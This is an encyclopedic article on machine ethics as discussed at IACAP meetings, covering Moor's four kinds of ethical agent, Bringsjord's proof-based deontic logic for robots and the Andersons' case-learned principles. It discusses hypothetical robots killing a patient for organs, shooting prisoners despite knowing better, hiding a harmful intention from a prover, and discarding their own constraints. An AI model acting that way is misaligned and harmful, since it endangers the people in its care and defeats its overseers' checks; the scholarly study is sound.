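# Machine Ethics at the International Association for Computing and Philosophy

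## The association, its meetings and the idea of an ethical machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines the capacity to act on ethical considerations. It is a different subject from the ethics of the people who build, sell or use machines, which includes questions such as whether a company should market a robot nanny at all. A researcher in machine ethics asks what the robot would have to represent, weigh or learn to treat a child well. Some researchers want to build a device that works. Others hope that spelling out a moral theory in enough detail for a computer to run it will show where the theory is vague, and a researcher can have both aims.

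Machine ethics uses two terms from moral philosophy. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong. In a stricter sense, it is also one that others can hold responsible for those actions. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it consideration for its own sake. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, while a healthy adult is both. Philosophers have generally assumed that every agent is also a patient, though Thomas Powers has raised the possibility that some computers might be agents but not patients. In this literature, an "artificial moral agent" is a machine built to make moral decisions, but philosophers dispute whether any such machine is a moral agent in the strict sense.

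Six people did much to found machine ethics: James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College; Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher; Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science; Wendell Wallach, a writer on the ethics of technology; and Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Moor and Bringsjord were also founding members of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), whose conferences were one of the regular venues for this work.

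### From teaching software to a yearly conference

IACAP grew out of an interest in software for teaching philosophy. IACAP's *History* traces that interest to VALID, a logic program that the philosopher Patrick Suppes developed in the 1970s, and to the personal computers of the early 1980s. Philosophers held sessions on computers and teaching at a workshop in Toledo, Ohio, in 1984, and a panel at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association (APA) compared logic programs the following spring. Those conversations led to the first conference devoted solely to philosophy and computers, the "Workshop for Developers of CAI in Philosophy", held at Cleveland State University on 22 and 23 March 1986. CAI stands for computer-assisted instruction, and the sessions were practical.

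Yearly Computing and Philosophy (CAP) conferences followed, with the first four at Michigan State, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The topics broadened as philosophers began to use computers in their own research. Robert Cavalier became the series' de facto director. After 1992 the conference settled at Carnegie Mellon, and from 2001 it spread first to Oregon and then abroad. IACAP lists a European meeting in Glasgow in March 2003 and an Asia-Pacific one in Canberra that November. The association ratified its constitution in 2004.

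For some years the regional conference series ran side by side, with NA-CAP in North America, E-CAP in Europe and AP-CAP in Asia and the Pacific. In 2009 there were five meetings, one each in Bloomington, Barcelona and Tokyo and two in Mexico City. After the 2010 North American conference, as the presidency passed from Luciano Floridi to Anthony Beavers, the association decided to merge the series into a single yearly conference. The first took place in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 2011.

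### Where machine ethics first met

The field's first gatherings took place outside the association. In 2002 a conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany, included a workshop on how people and AI systems make decisions, which covered ethics along with thought and emotion. George Lasker, who organised the conference, invited Iva Smit to chair the workshop, and Wallach joined her as co-chair in several later years. Allen, both Andersons, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Steve Torrance took part over those years. In 2005 the Andersons organised a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, the first on machine ethics held by the AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence.

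Individual authors worked on machine ethics before there were meetings on it. Moor asked in a 1979 article whether there are decisions computers should never make, and in 1995 whether ethics is computable. Peter Danielson published a book on the subject, *Artificial Morality*, in 1992. In Sanremo in 2004, Gianmarco Veruggio chaired the first international symposium on what he called roboethics. Roboethics is a neighbouring field because it is mainly about the conduct of the people who build robots.

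By 2006, machine ethics had a literature, a workshop series and a symposium. The computing and philosophy meetings introduced the field, which had begun elsewhere, to logicians, philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists who had come for other topics.

### Troy in 2006, Birmingham in 2012

Bringsjord hosted the North American meeting of August 2006 at Rensselaer, in Troy, New York. Six days before it opened, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2006), in *Rensselaer To Host North American Computing and Philosophy Conference*, announced that he would moderate a special session on "Robot Ethics", open to the press. Its topic was the "imminent arrival" of robots autonomous and powerful enough to harm people. William Rapaport, who worked on programs that understand and reason in natural language, was to give the keynote address. Other speakers included Peter Ludlow, a philosopher who ran a newspaper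 inside the virtual world Second Life, and two artists whose remote-controlled robots had performed in a play. Bringsjord was also engineering "E" at the time, a synthetic character meant to be genuinely evil.

The advance notice shows that the organisers gave robot ethics its own session and that Bringsjord was to run it. It assigns no speakers to that session, so it can't establish that a particular argument was presented in Troy.

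The record for 2012 is much fuller. For the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, IACAP met jointly with the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), the British AI society, at the University of Birmingham from 2 to 6 July. The PhilEvents listing, *AISB/IACAP World Congress*, includes eighteen symposia, one of them cancelled, and names Allen, Floridi, the AI researcher Aaron Sloman and Stephen Wolfram as speakers. The printed proceedings, *38th Annual Convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), have fourteen parts and open with a foreword by the congress chairs, John Barnden, Manfred Kerber and Anthony Beavers, who was then IACAP's president.

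The symposium "The Machine Question: AI, Ethics, and Moral Responsibility", held on 3 and 4 July, was one of three under the heading "Ethics, Morality, AI and Mind". In the call for papers, which the International Society for Presence Research circulated as ISPR's *Call* (2012), the organisers wrote that they wanted to bring together philosophers, AI scientists and robotics engineers. Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012), the last of whom had also gone to Baden-Baden, edited the proceedings, *The Machine Question*. The papers included *Moral agency, moral responsibility, and artefacts* (2012), and the journal *Philosophy and Technology* later published a special issue of work selected competitively from the symposium. The introduction to that issue uses "moral subject" for anything that is a moral agent, a moral patient or both.

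That definition marks a change from the 2006 session in Troy, which was about machines that might hurt people. In Birmingham, the contributors asked whether a machine could be answerable for what it does and whether people could owe it anything.

A separate symposium at the congress, "Moral Cognition & Theory of Mind", was closer to engineering. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello edited it for publication. Gordon Briggs wrote about machine ethics and the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter to an action. Antoni Gomila wrote about moral emotions for autonomous agents.

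### Prizes

IACAP gives the Covey Award to senior scholars of computing and philosophy and the Herbert A. Simon Award to scholars early in their careers. It lists Bringsjord as the Covey winner for 2014 and Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, as the winner for 2018. It lists John Sullins of Sonoma State University, who has written on whether robots can be moral agents, as the Simon winner for 2011. IACAP also has a prize for graduate students, which Matteo Turilli of Oxford won in 2009 for "Translating Ethical Requirements into Software Specification", a title very close to the subject of machine ethics.

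The association's reasons for its awards are harder to establish. IACAP's *2014 Covey, Simon, and Goldberg Memorial Award Winners* explains the choice of Bringsjord only in the award's general terms, a "substantial record of innovative research". A longer citation for Johnson appears among the older notices on IACAP's *Call for Nominations* page. It credits her with one of the first computer ethics textbooks, in 1985, and mentions a project on the ethics of artificial agents and recent writing on AI and robots. Johnson could not attend the Warsaw meeting, so the association gave her the award in her absence.

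Moor received the Barwise Prize in 2006 and Allen in 2013. The APA awards the prize, though IACAP first proposed it and lists the winners on its awards page. Neither man has received IACAP's Covey Award, and Wallach and the Andersons have received neither prize. Both prizes are for whole careers, so they are a fair sign that philosophers of computing took the winners seriously, but a poor guide to whose design was best.

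### Twente and Kansas

By 2025 the vocabulary had changed. IACAP and the AISB met jointly again that year, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. IACAP's *1-3 July 2025, University of Twente, NL* (2024) lists Philip Brey, Vincent Müller and Emily Sullivan as keynote speakers. *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists six tracks, and the one nearest to machine ethics is called "Moral and Legal AI Alignment". Alignment is, roughly, the work of getting an AI system's conduct to match human values.

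Bertram Lomfeld and Daniel Hromada, who organised that track, wrote the editorial that introduces its papers. They argue that no AI is neutral, because people make choices at every stage of collecting, cleaning and interpreting data. Since values differ across the world, they think the core task is to debate which standards a system should follow, and the technical problem comes second. They cite Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* once, as a label for an older debate about AI that governs itself. Moor, Bringsjord and the Andersons appear in none of the editorial's 43 references.

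The papers show this shift. Luca Rivelli argues that no ethics for AI can come from data alone, since a human has to make a normative choice somewhere. Simon Münker gave moral questionnaires to language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and found that they tend to flatten the differences between cultures. Hromada and Lomfeld propose a way to measure which values small models favour. In 2005 a researcher had to ask how to get any ethics into a machine, whereas these contributors assume that the machine has already absorbed a good deal of moral opinion and ask whose opinion it is.

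There is also a track on moral patients, in this case animals. The printed volume, Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues' *IACAP/AISB Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI 2025* (2025), includes a paper by Catia Faria on the autonomy of wild animals and one by Christoph Krüger and Sam Tucker Davis on teaching language models to think "beyond species". A third group of papers is about human control over medical AI. The aim there is to keep the decision with people, which is nearly the opposite of the aim of machine ethics.

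The call for abstracts is the best guide to the 2026 conference, at the University of Kansas from 15 to 17 July. It listed sixteen general tracks, one of which covers the ethics of AI, computation, information and robotics together. The special tracks were on automation in science, the epistemology of machine learning, and how philosophers should use language models in their own work. Gualtiero Piccinini and Tom Sterkenburg were to give the prize lectures, and neither is an ethicist. IACAP's *2026 Covey Award Winner* (2026) honours Piccinini for work on computation and cognition, and its *2026 Simon Award Winner* (2026) honours Sterkenburg, who studies the foundations of machine learning.

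The University of Kansas' Center for Cyber Social Dynamics hosted the meeting, according to PhilEvents' *IACAP 2026*. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate there, has argued that a system can imitate a moral agent without being one. The university's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* reports on this work.

In *New*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Weinberg (2026) announced another venue in IACAP's field, Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing, a yearly volume with its own conference in Washington. Its executive editor, Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, complains that many philosophers of AI have had to work without "a real community around them". IACAP's conferences were forty years old by then, so either Lazar exaggerates or they never reached much of the profession. The second explanation is more plausible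 because Lazar also says that the subject has often been at the margins of philosophy.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor gives the most useful classification of what an "ethical machine" might be. It was published outside IACAP, first in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006 and then in the APA's newsletter on computing, as *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor 2007). Moor uses "robot" to include software and distinguishes at least four kinds of agent.

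An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Another is the robotic camel jockey, which Moor writes reduced the need for slave boys to ride camels in Qatar. The robot has no ethics built into it, and all the good it does comes from its effect on the boys.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethics into it, usually for safety or security. A cash machine has to hand over the right amount of money, so it checks the customer's balance and often limits daily withdrawals. Aircraft have devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near. Moor describes these as designed reflexes for fixed situations. Unethical behavior can also be built in, as with a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. A machine can also go from ethical to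 unethical, as when computers with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits, did no harm until 2000 but a lot afterwards.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, process it, and work out what to do. When its principles conflict, it can find a resolution that fits the facts. Moor says such an agent acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it. By contrast, a cash machine pays out honestly without using any principle of honesty in its calculations. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, are explicit agents in this sense, but they also show that an explicit agent can have bad principles. A household robot that took literally the law against letting humans come to harm might leave to protect strangers, or block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

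Full ethical agents can make ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. They also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things), which people usually attribute to one another. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit agents, partly out of prudence. They would be sophisticated enough to interest philosophers and to matter in practice, "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist." Implicit agents alone would be too modest a goal, and a programme aimed at full agents would have to wait until philosophers settled the metaphysics of consciousness and free will, which nobody expects soon. Engineers can start work on explicit agents while that debate continues.

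Moor concedes that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", as a small extension of the cash machine example shows. Suppose the bank lets a customer exceed the daily limit in a medical emergency. Later it adds a check on whether the emergency is plausible, and later still a formula that weighs the customer's need against the risk of theft. No single addition introduces moral reasoning, yet the final machine looks much more like an explicit agent than the first one did. The cases at either end remain clear, but checking whether the program contains an ethical rule can't settle which kind of agent a machine is.

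The definition itself has a second weakness. Moor asks that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. This lenient condition fits poorly with his demand that the machine act *from* its principles, which seems to be a claim about its internal workings. Moor addresses this with the "intentional stance", an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can predict what a complicated system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without supposing that it believes or wants anything as a human does. An observer taking this approach credits the robot with a belief in certain principles, a grasp of the facts and a desire to do right, and then watches whether its conduct fits.

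How well a given machine handles ethics is then an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. An assessor could compare the machine's decisions with human judgments about the same cases, or ask it to justify its decisions. Moor trusts the justifications more, since ethical standards are fuzzy and competent people disagree about verdicts. Whether anyone should use a competent machine is a separate question. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. Moor's best case for handing a decision over is disaster relief. People distributed aid incompetently after Hurricane Katrina, and a machine that can track large amounts of information might do better, perhaps even at deciding whom to help first.

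Moor takes no side on how a machine would acquire ethical knowledge. Programmers might write a large script that picks out the morally relevant information and processes it, in the style of early AI. Or the machine might acquire its ethics through the training of a neural network, or through a genetic algorithm, which breeds better programs from the more successful ones.

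## Robots that act only on what a formal code permits

Moor left open how an explicit ethical agent would come by its ethics. Bringsjord's answer is that people should write the ethics down in a formal logic and build the robot so that it acts only when it has a proof that the logic permits the action. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, described the method in a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that the Andersons edited, so it reached print outside IACAP. ("Logicist" AI is AI that works by explicit logical reasoning.)

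The case for the method is strongest when the robot can kill someone. Suppose a hospital wants a machine to run its life support. The engineers could test it on many cases and trust it once it had done well on all of them. But a machine can pass every trial and still do something terrible in the next situation, which may differ from all the trials. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, including those that nobody thought to test. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides, was blunter: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." (Enumerative induction is the inference from past successes to future ones.)

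Bringsjord and his co-authors add that ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue about them logically, so a moral code can be expressed more naturally in logic than in numerical weights. They wrote partly to rebut Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that AI would inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally.

### From a code to a proof

Human overseers first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories, and overseers may mix them, for instance by using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a strict duty-based rule on mercy killing. The code also needs local detail, such as which medical procedures it permits in which circumstances.

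Logicians then translate the code into a deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They add general truths about time and action, and facts about the place where the robot will work, such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot uses all of these to look for a proof that its next action is permissible. It must also perform the actions that the code makes obligatory, so it can violate the code by doing nothing.

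If the automated reasoner can't settle a question, the robot suspends what it is doing and people take over, using software that lets them direct the reasoning. They have to be able to read the proofs, so the authors chose natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue, in which one supposes something, derives a consequence, and then drops the supposition. Many automated provers instead use resolution, which few people can follow. The authors don't discuss the risk of suspending the robot. In intensive care, a robot that stops to wait for a committee may harm the patient.

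Standard deontic logic has one basic operator. The formula ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. P is forbidden when ○¬P holds, and permitted when it does not, that is, when ¬○¬P. Two axioms do most of the work:

○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q)

○P → ¬○¬P

The first means that if it ought to be the case that P implies Q, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case too. The second means that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

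This logic does not represent agents, so "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" does not specify who is responsible for giving it to her. The paper therefore uses a richer logic from the philosopher John Horty, in which ⊖ᵣP means that robot r *ought to see to it* that P.

### An intensive care unit in 2020

The worked example is set in a hospital in 2020, which was then in the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and recovering. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain. R1 could end H1's life support without permission to supply organs to five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

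There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and O is a code for R2 closer to common sense. J∗ contains J and extends it to R2, while O∗ contains O and extends it to R1. Two of them look like this, lightly condensed:

J → ⊖ᵣ₁(end life support)

O∗ → O ∧ ⊖ᵣ₁¬(end life support)

| Code in force | R1 and the life support | R2 and the drug | Does the best outcome provably follow? |
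|---|---|---|---|
| J | ought to end it | no rule | No |
| O | no rule | ought not to delay it | No |
| J∗ | ought to end it | ought to delay it | No |
| O∗ | ought not to end it | ought not to delay it | Yes |

The authors rank proper care for both patients as the best outcome, and R1 killing H1 while R2 withholds the drug as the worst. They assume that the robots meet their most stringent obligations, then use a prover to check whether the best outcome follows under each code. It follows only under O∗. Code J fails because R1 kills its patient. Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it has no rule about life support, so nobody can prove that H1 survives.

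The overseers choose O∗ because it leads to the outcome they ranked highest, and they ranked the outcomes by hand before any proof began. Under J∗, the same software would derive just as rigorously that R1 ought to kill H1.

### Weak will and double effect

A robot might also have a good code and fail to act on it. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) examined akrasia, or weakness of will. Their human example, Jones, knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and sincerely wants not to, but does it anyway in good company. They hold that only persons can suffer the full condition and that robots can't be persons, but that a robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. A military robot might know that it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge, desire to hold its fire, and still decide to shoot. Knowing the code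 and desiring to follow it are therefore not enough, so the robot's decisions have to be checked against the code before it acts on them.

Other cases depend on what the agent intends. The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) turned it into conditions that a prover can check. The action must not be forbidden, and its net benefit must exceed a set threshold. The agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and the bad effects must not be the means to the good ones. They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been different.

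The program decides whether a harm is a means to a benefit by removing every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checking whether the benefit still occurs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. The switch would still save the two if the third person were absent, so that death is a side effect and the action passes. In the other version, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Nothing would stop the trolley without that person, so the death is a means and the action fails. The prover checked this condition in less than half a second in each case.

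The results match most people's judgments in experiments. However, an action passes the check on bad intentions if the prover cannot derive from its statements about the robot that the robot intends harm, so a robot with a harmful intention can pass if those statements omit it.

According to the paper, the method needs access to intentions. In its example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody could tell from behaviour alone which car complies. A complete black box therefore cannot be verified, and asking it what it intends means trusting its answer.

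People also consider intentions when they assign blame. Bello and Bringsjord had contributed two papers on this to the moral cognition symposium at the 2012 Birmingham congress, so this part of the programme was presented through IACAP. One paper was about folk intuitions and the mental architecture behind moral judgment. The other began to develop a computational account of how people infer one another's mental states to attribute responsibility.

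### Power and autonomy in Delaware

The robots in all this work are called "autonomous", but Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) complain in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* that the word can describe anything from a purely reactive device to something much like a human mind. Bringsjord tried to define it at the joint meeting of IACAP and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology at the University of Delaware in June 2015. He proposed that a machine's danger depends on its power and its autonomy, both of which come in degrees. On his account, a robot acts autonomously if it performs the action, has considered both doing it and not doing it, wanted to do it, decided to do it, and was able either to do it or not.

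Mario Verdicchio, who also spoke there, accepted much of this but denied that wanting is enough. He argued that a machine pursuing a goal its makers gave it is still their instrument, however complicated it becomes, and that machine ethics is necessary only once a machine sets its own goals. *An Analysis of Machine Ethics from the Perspective of Autonomy* (Verdicchio 2017) concludes that the real need is for the ordinary ethics that guides human researchers.

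Suppose the hospital gives R1 the single fixed goal of keeping as many patients alive as possible, and R1 works out for itself that H1's organs would save five people. The hospital set the goal, but nobody foresaw the means. Verdicchio discusses an organ-donor case of this kind in a note. He grants that it raises an ethical problem but denies that it calls for machine ethics, and he asks whether anyone wants to equip machines with "faulty theories".

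That is a fair point against code J, but it doesn't tell the hospital how to keep R1 from killing H1. Verdicchio could reply that responsible engineers should supply "never kill a patient" as one more goal, and that would work for a danger they know about. But nobody can list every bad plan in advance. To exclude the unforeseen ones, engineers have to give the machine general concepts, such as harm and consent, and a way to apply them to new plans, which is machine ethics on any ordinary definition. A machine that could revise its own goals would be a deeper worry, because it might also discard its constraints, but even machines that can't do this need machine ethics.

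In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) later named intelligence as a source of danger, in addition to power and autonomy. This helps answer Verdicchio, since finding a means that nobody expected takes intelligence.

### Objections about the premises

The method doesn't settle who chooses the code. Bringsjord and his co-authors consider this a merit because their tool can serve whatever ethics the overseers hold. But they strongly recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death work if ethicists and computer scientists can't express the governing principles in clear English. That would keep some bad machines out of hospitals, but it wouldn't rule out a vicious code that is clearly written.

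A harder objection concerns how the robot turns what it sees into the premises of a proof. At the Birmingham symposium, Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* made the ethics as simple as possible to isolate this difficulty. His imagined robot has one rule, never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and it knocks down the cans, because nobody gave it the premise that driving forward would topple them.

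A programmer can add that premise, but the tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the programmer adds a rule for every such possibility, the robot can spend all its time working through consequences that are nearly all irrelevant, which is the frame problem applied to morals. Briggs then considers an operator who lies, claiming that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the owner has given the tower away. A robot that stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order resists these tricks, but it also becomes useless to people who simply mixed up the towers.

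In each of these failures, the moral reasoning is correct but a premise is missing or false. Briggs doesn't think the problems are insoluble, and suggests that the robot might ask its operator what they know and intend. Bringsjord's group, the RAIR Lab at Rensselaer, has also worked on relevance in spoken orders to robots. According to the 2006 paper, provers were already fast enough to handle a realistic set of premises, which would contain no more than about four million formulas. Speed doesn't help, however, if the set omits a premise the robot needs, such as the one about falling cans.

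False premises also weaken the original argument against testing. A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and one premise will be something like "the patient in this bed is H2". The hospital can learn whether the robot's camera identifies patients reliably only by testing it, which is the kind of evidence that Bringsjord said would get people killed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their system had no way to handle uncertainty. Proof is still useful because it removes errors in reasoning and leaves other errors in explicit statements that people can check.

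Even true premises can lead to a contradiction in this logic. The 2006 paper gives an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell her he will. He doesn't operate. By the first axiom above he ought to tell her, and by the last two statements he ought not to, which contradicts the second axiom. From a contradiction, standard logic can prove anything, including that any action is permissible. Some logics avoid this, and the authors were working on mechanising them. For the association's next meeting, in Ferrara, IACAP's *2016 Annual Meeting* (2016) lists a talk by Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on a related approach, non-monotonic machine ethics, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

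### Language models as translators

In 2006 Bringsjord and his co-authors assumed that nobody could simply give a robot a moral code in English. They also promised proofs explained in English, but that took time. The RAIR Lab's publication list (2022) includes a paper whose title still begins "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations". Language models have since made it much easier to translate between English and formal logic.

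Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, paired two models, GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek, with the proof program Isabelle and tested them on 103 cases, many of them from bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. The model translates all three into logic, and Isabelle looks for a proof. If Isabelle finds none, the model is given the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. GPT-4o with KD, essentially the standard deontic logic described above, had the best result, producing valid explanations in 77.67% of cases. The logics built to handle broken duties like Jones's were more prone to syntax errors.

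So the laborious work of formalising a code by hand is less of an obstacle than it was, but the objection about false premises still applies. In one case, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to treat him. The first proof in KD failed. GPT-4o repaired it by adding the premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treating no longer holds. This premise nearly restates the conclusion. Isabelle can certify that the conclusion follows from it, but a person still has to decide whether to accept the premise.

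In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) asked models to apply tax law, immigration rules and airline baggage policies to particular cases, where much of the difficulty lies in finding the few relevant provisions. When the models could search the rules with software tools instead of reading everything at once, GPT-5.2's score on a set of hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, but a small Qwen model's fell from 34% to 11%. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none", and stronger models have appeared since, so 60% should not be read as an upper limit. The researchers warn against letting the systems they tested decide such cases alone. The search also covers only written rules, whereas Briggs's robot needed to notice a fact about the room.

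*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes replacing the three verdicts of deontic logic with a numerical degree of compliance for each norm, which would suit the continuous control of a moving robot. A surgical robot could then detect that it is drifting toward a violation before it commits one. But the number measures only how well an action fits the norm, so a robot that has mistaken H1 for H2 could score highly while treating the wrong patient.

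## Principles learned from cases, and mixed designs

Bringsjord's method starts from a finished moral code. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson thought nobody had one, since ethicists have never settled how to weigh conflicting duties. But ethicists agree about many particular cases, and the Andersons proposed to collect those verdicts and have a machine infer a principle that fits them. They published this work in magazines and through AAAI, not through IACAP.

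Their first program, Jeremy, was built on a complete theory, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, and how likely that was. The program turned the estimates into numbers, multiplied the two for each person, and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) abandoned the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five, much as code J did in Bringsjord's hospital.

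They preferred W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, each of which holds unless another duty outweighs it in a particular case. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. He offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between them. The Andersons objected that this lets people rationalise almost anything by declaring whichever duty suits them the strongest.

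### A patient refuses treatment

The Andersons' medical adviser, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm (nonmaleficence), do good (beneficence) and respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

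An ethicist first scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from +2 for the greatest satisfaction to −2 for a serious violation. In one case, a man refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, although it would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. The health worker can try again to change his mind or accept his refusal. Trying again scores +2 on avoiding harm, +2 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicist judges that the worker should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the man's own body. The program then subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting, which gives −4, −4 and +3.

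Anderson and colleagues trained the program on this case and three others:

| Refusal | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug for minor symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

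Reversing each case gives four examples of a wrong preference. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that is true of every right example and false of every wrong one. It begins with a rule so loose that any action counts as better than any other, and tightens it or adds alternatives until only the right examples pass. Write N, B and A for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy. One action is then better than another if at least one of these lines holds:

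A ≥ 3

N ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1

N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2

B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

The antibiotic case meets the condition on the top line. In plain English, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.

A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the scores could not fit even these four cases with sensible weights. If the weights are n, b and a, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a, so 4n + 4b > 4a. Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is true only if a is negative, and then respecting a patient's wishes would count against an action. The Andersons chose logical rules partly because fixed weights fail in this way.

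The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule was learned from four of them and also gave the right answer in the other 14. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an ethicist could write out every answer by hand. In nine of the 18 cases, the refusal is fully autonomous and the worker should simply accept it. The "right" answers also came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the 14 cases don't test the rule against independent judgment. The rule itself is more interesting, and the Andersons believed nobody had stated it before.

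Some of the moral decisions are built into the scale, so learning can't change them. Any second attempt at persuasion scores −1 on autonomy, whether it is a gentle "are you sure?" or an argument. So the man with the infection gets no second conversation, though many doctors would surely want one before letting him die.

### From adviser to robot

The Andersons next used the approach in a machine that acts. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good taking it could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes and reminds the patient once reminding comes out better than waiting. It emails the doctor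 only when the missed dose could cause harm or the loss of considerable benefit.

The Andersons believed that this was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle. They also described a day in the life of a hypothetical eldercare robot called EthEl, which takes messages, fetches a nurse for a resident in distress and goes back to its corner to recharge. They had built a reminder system with the same name.

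MedEthEx's rule allows a challenge only when the patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous, but Nao's principle lacks this condition. As Anderson and Anderson state it, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. None of the doctor's entries concerns the patient's reasons. MedEthEx would advise a nurse to leave the religious man alone, but on this description Nao would email his doctor, which is a mild intrusion but of a kind the original rule excluded.

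### GenEth and its five judges

Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method beyond medicine with GenEth, a program that has no duties built in. An ethicist enters cases and names the features that matter, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each one. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name another feature or use a finer scale.

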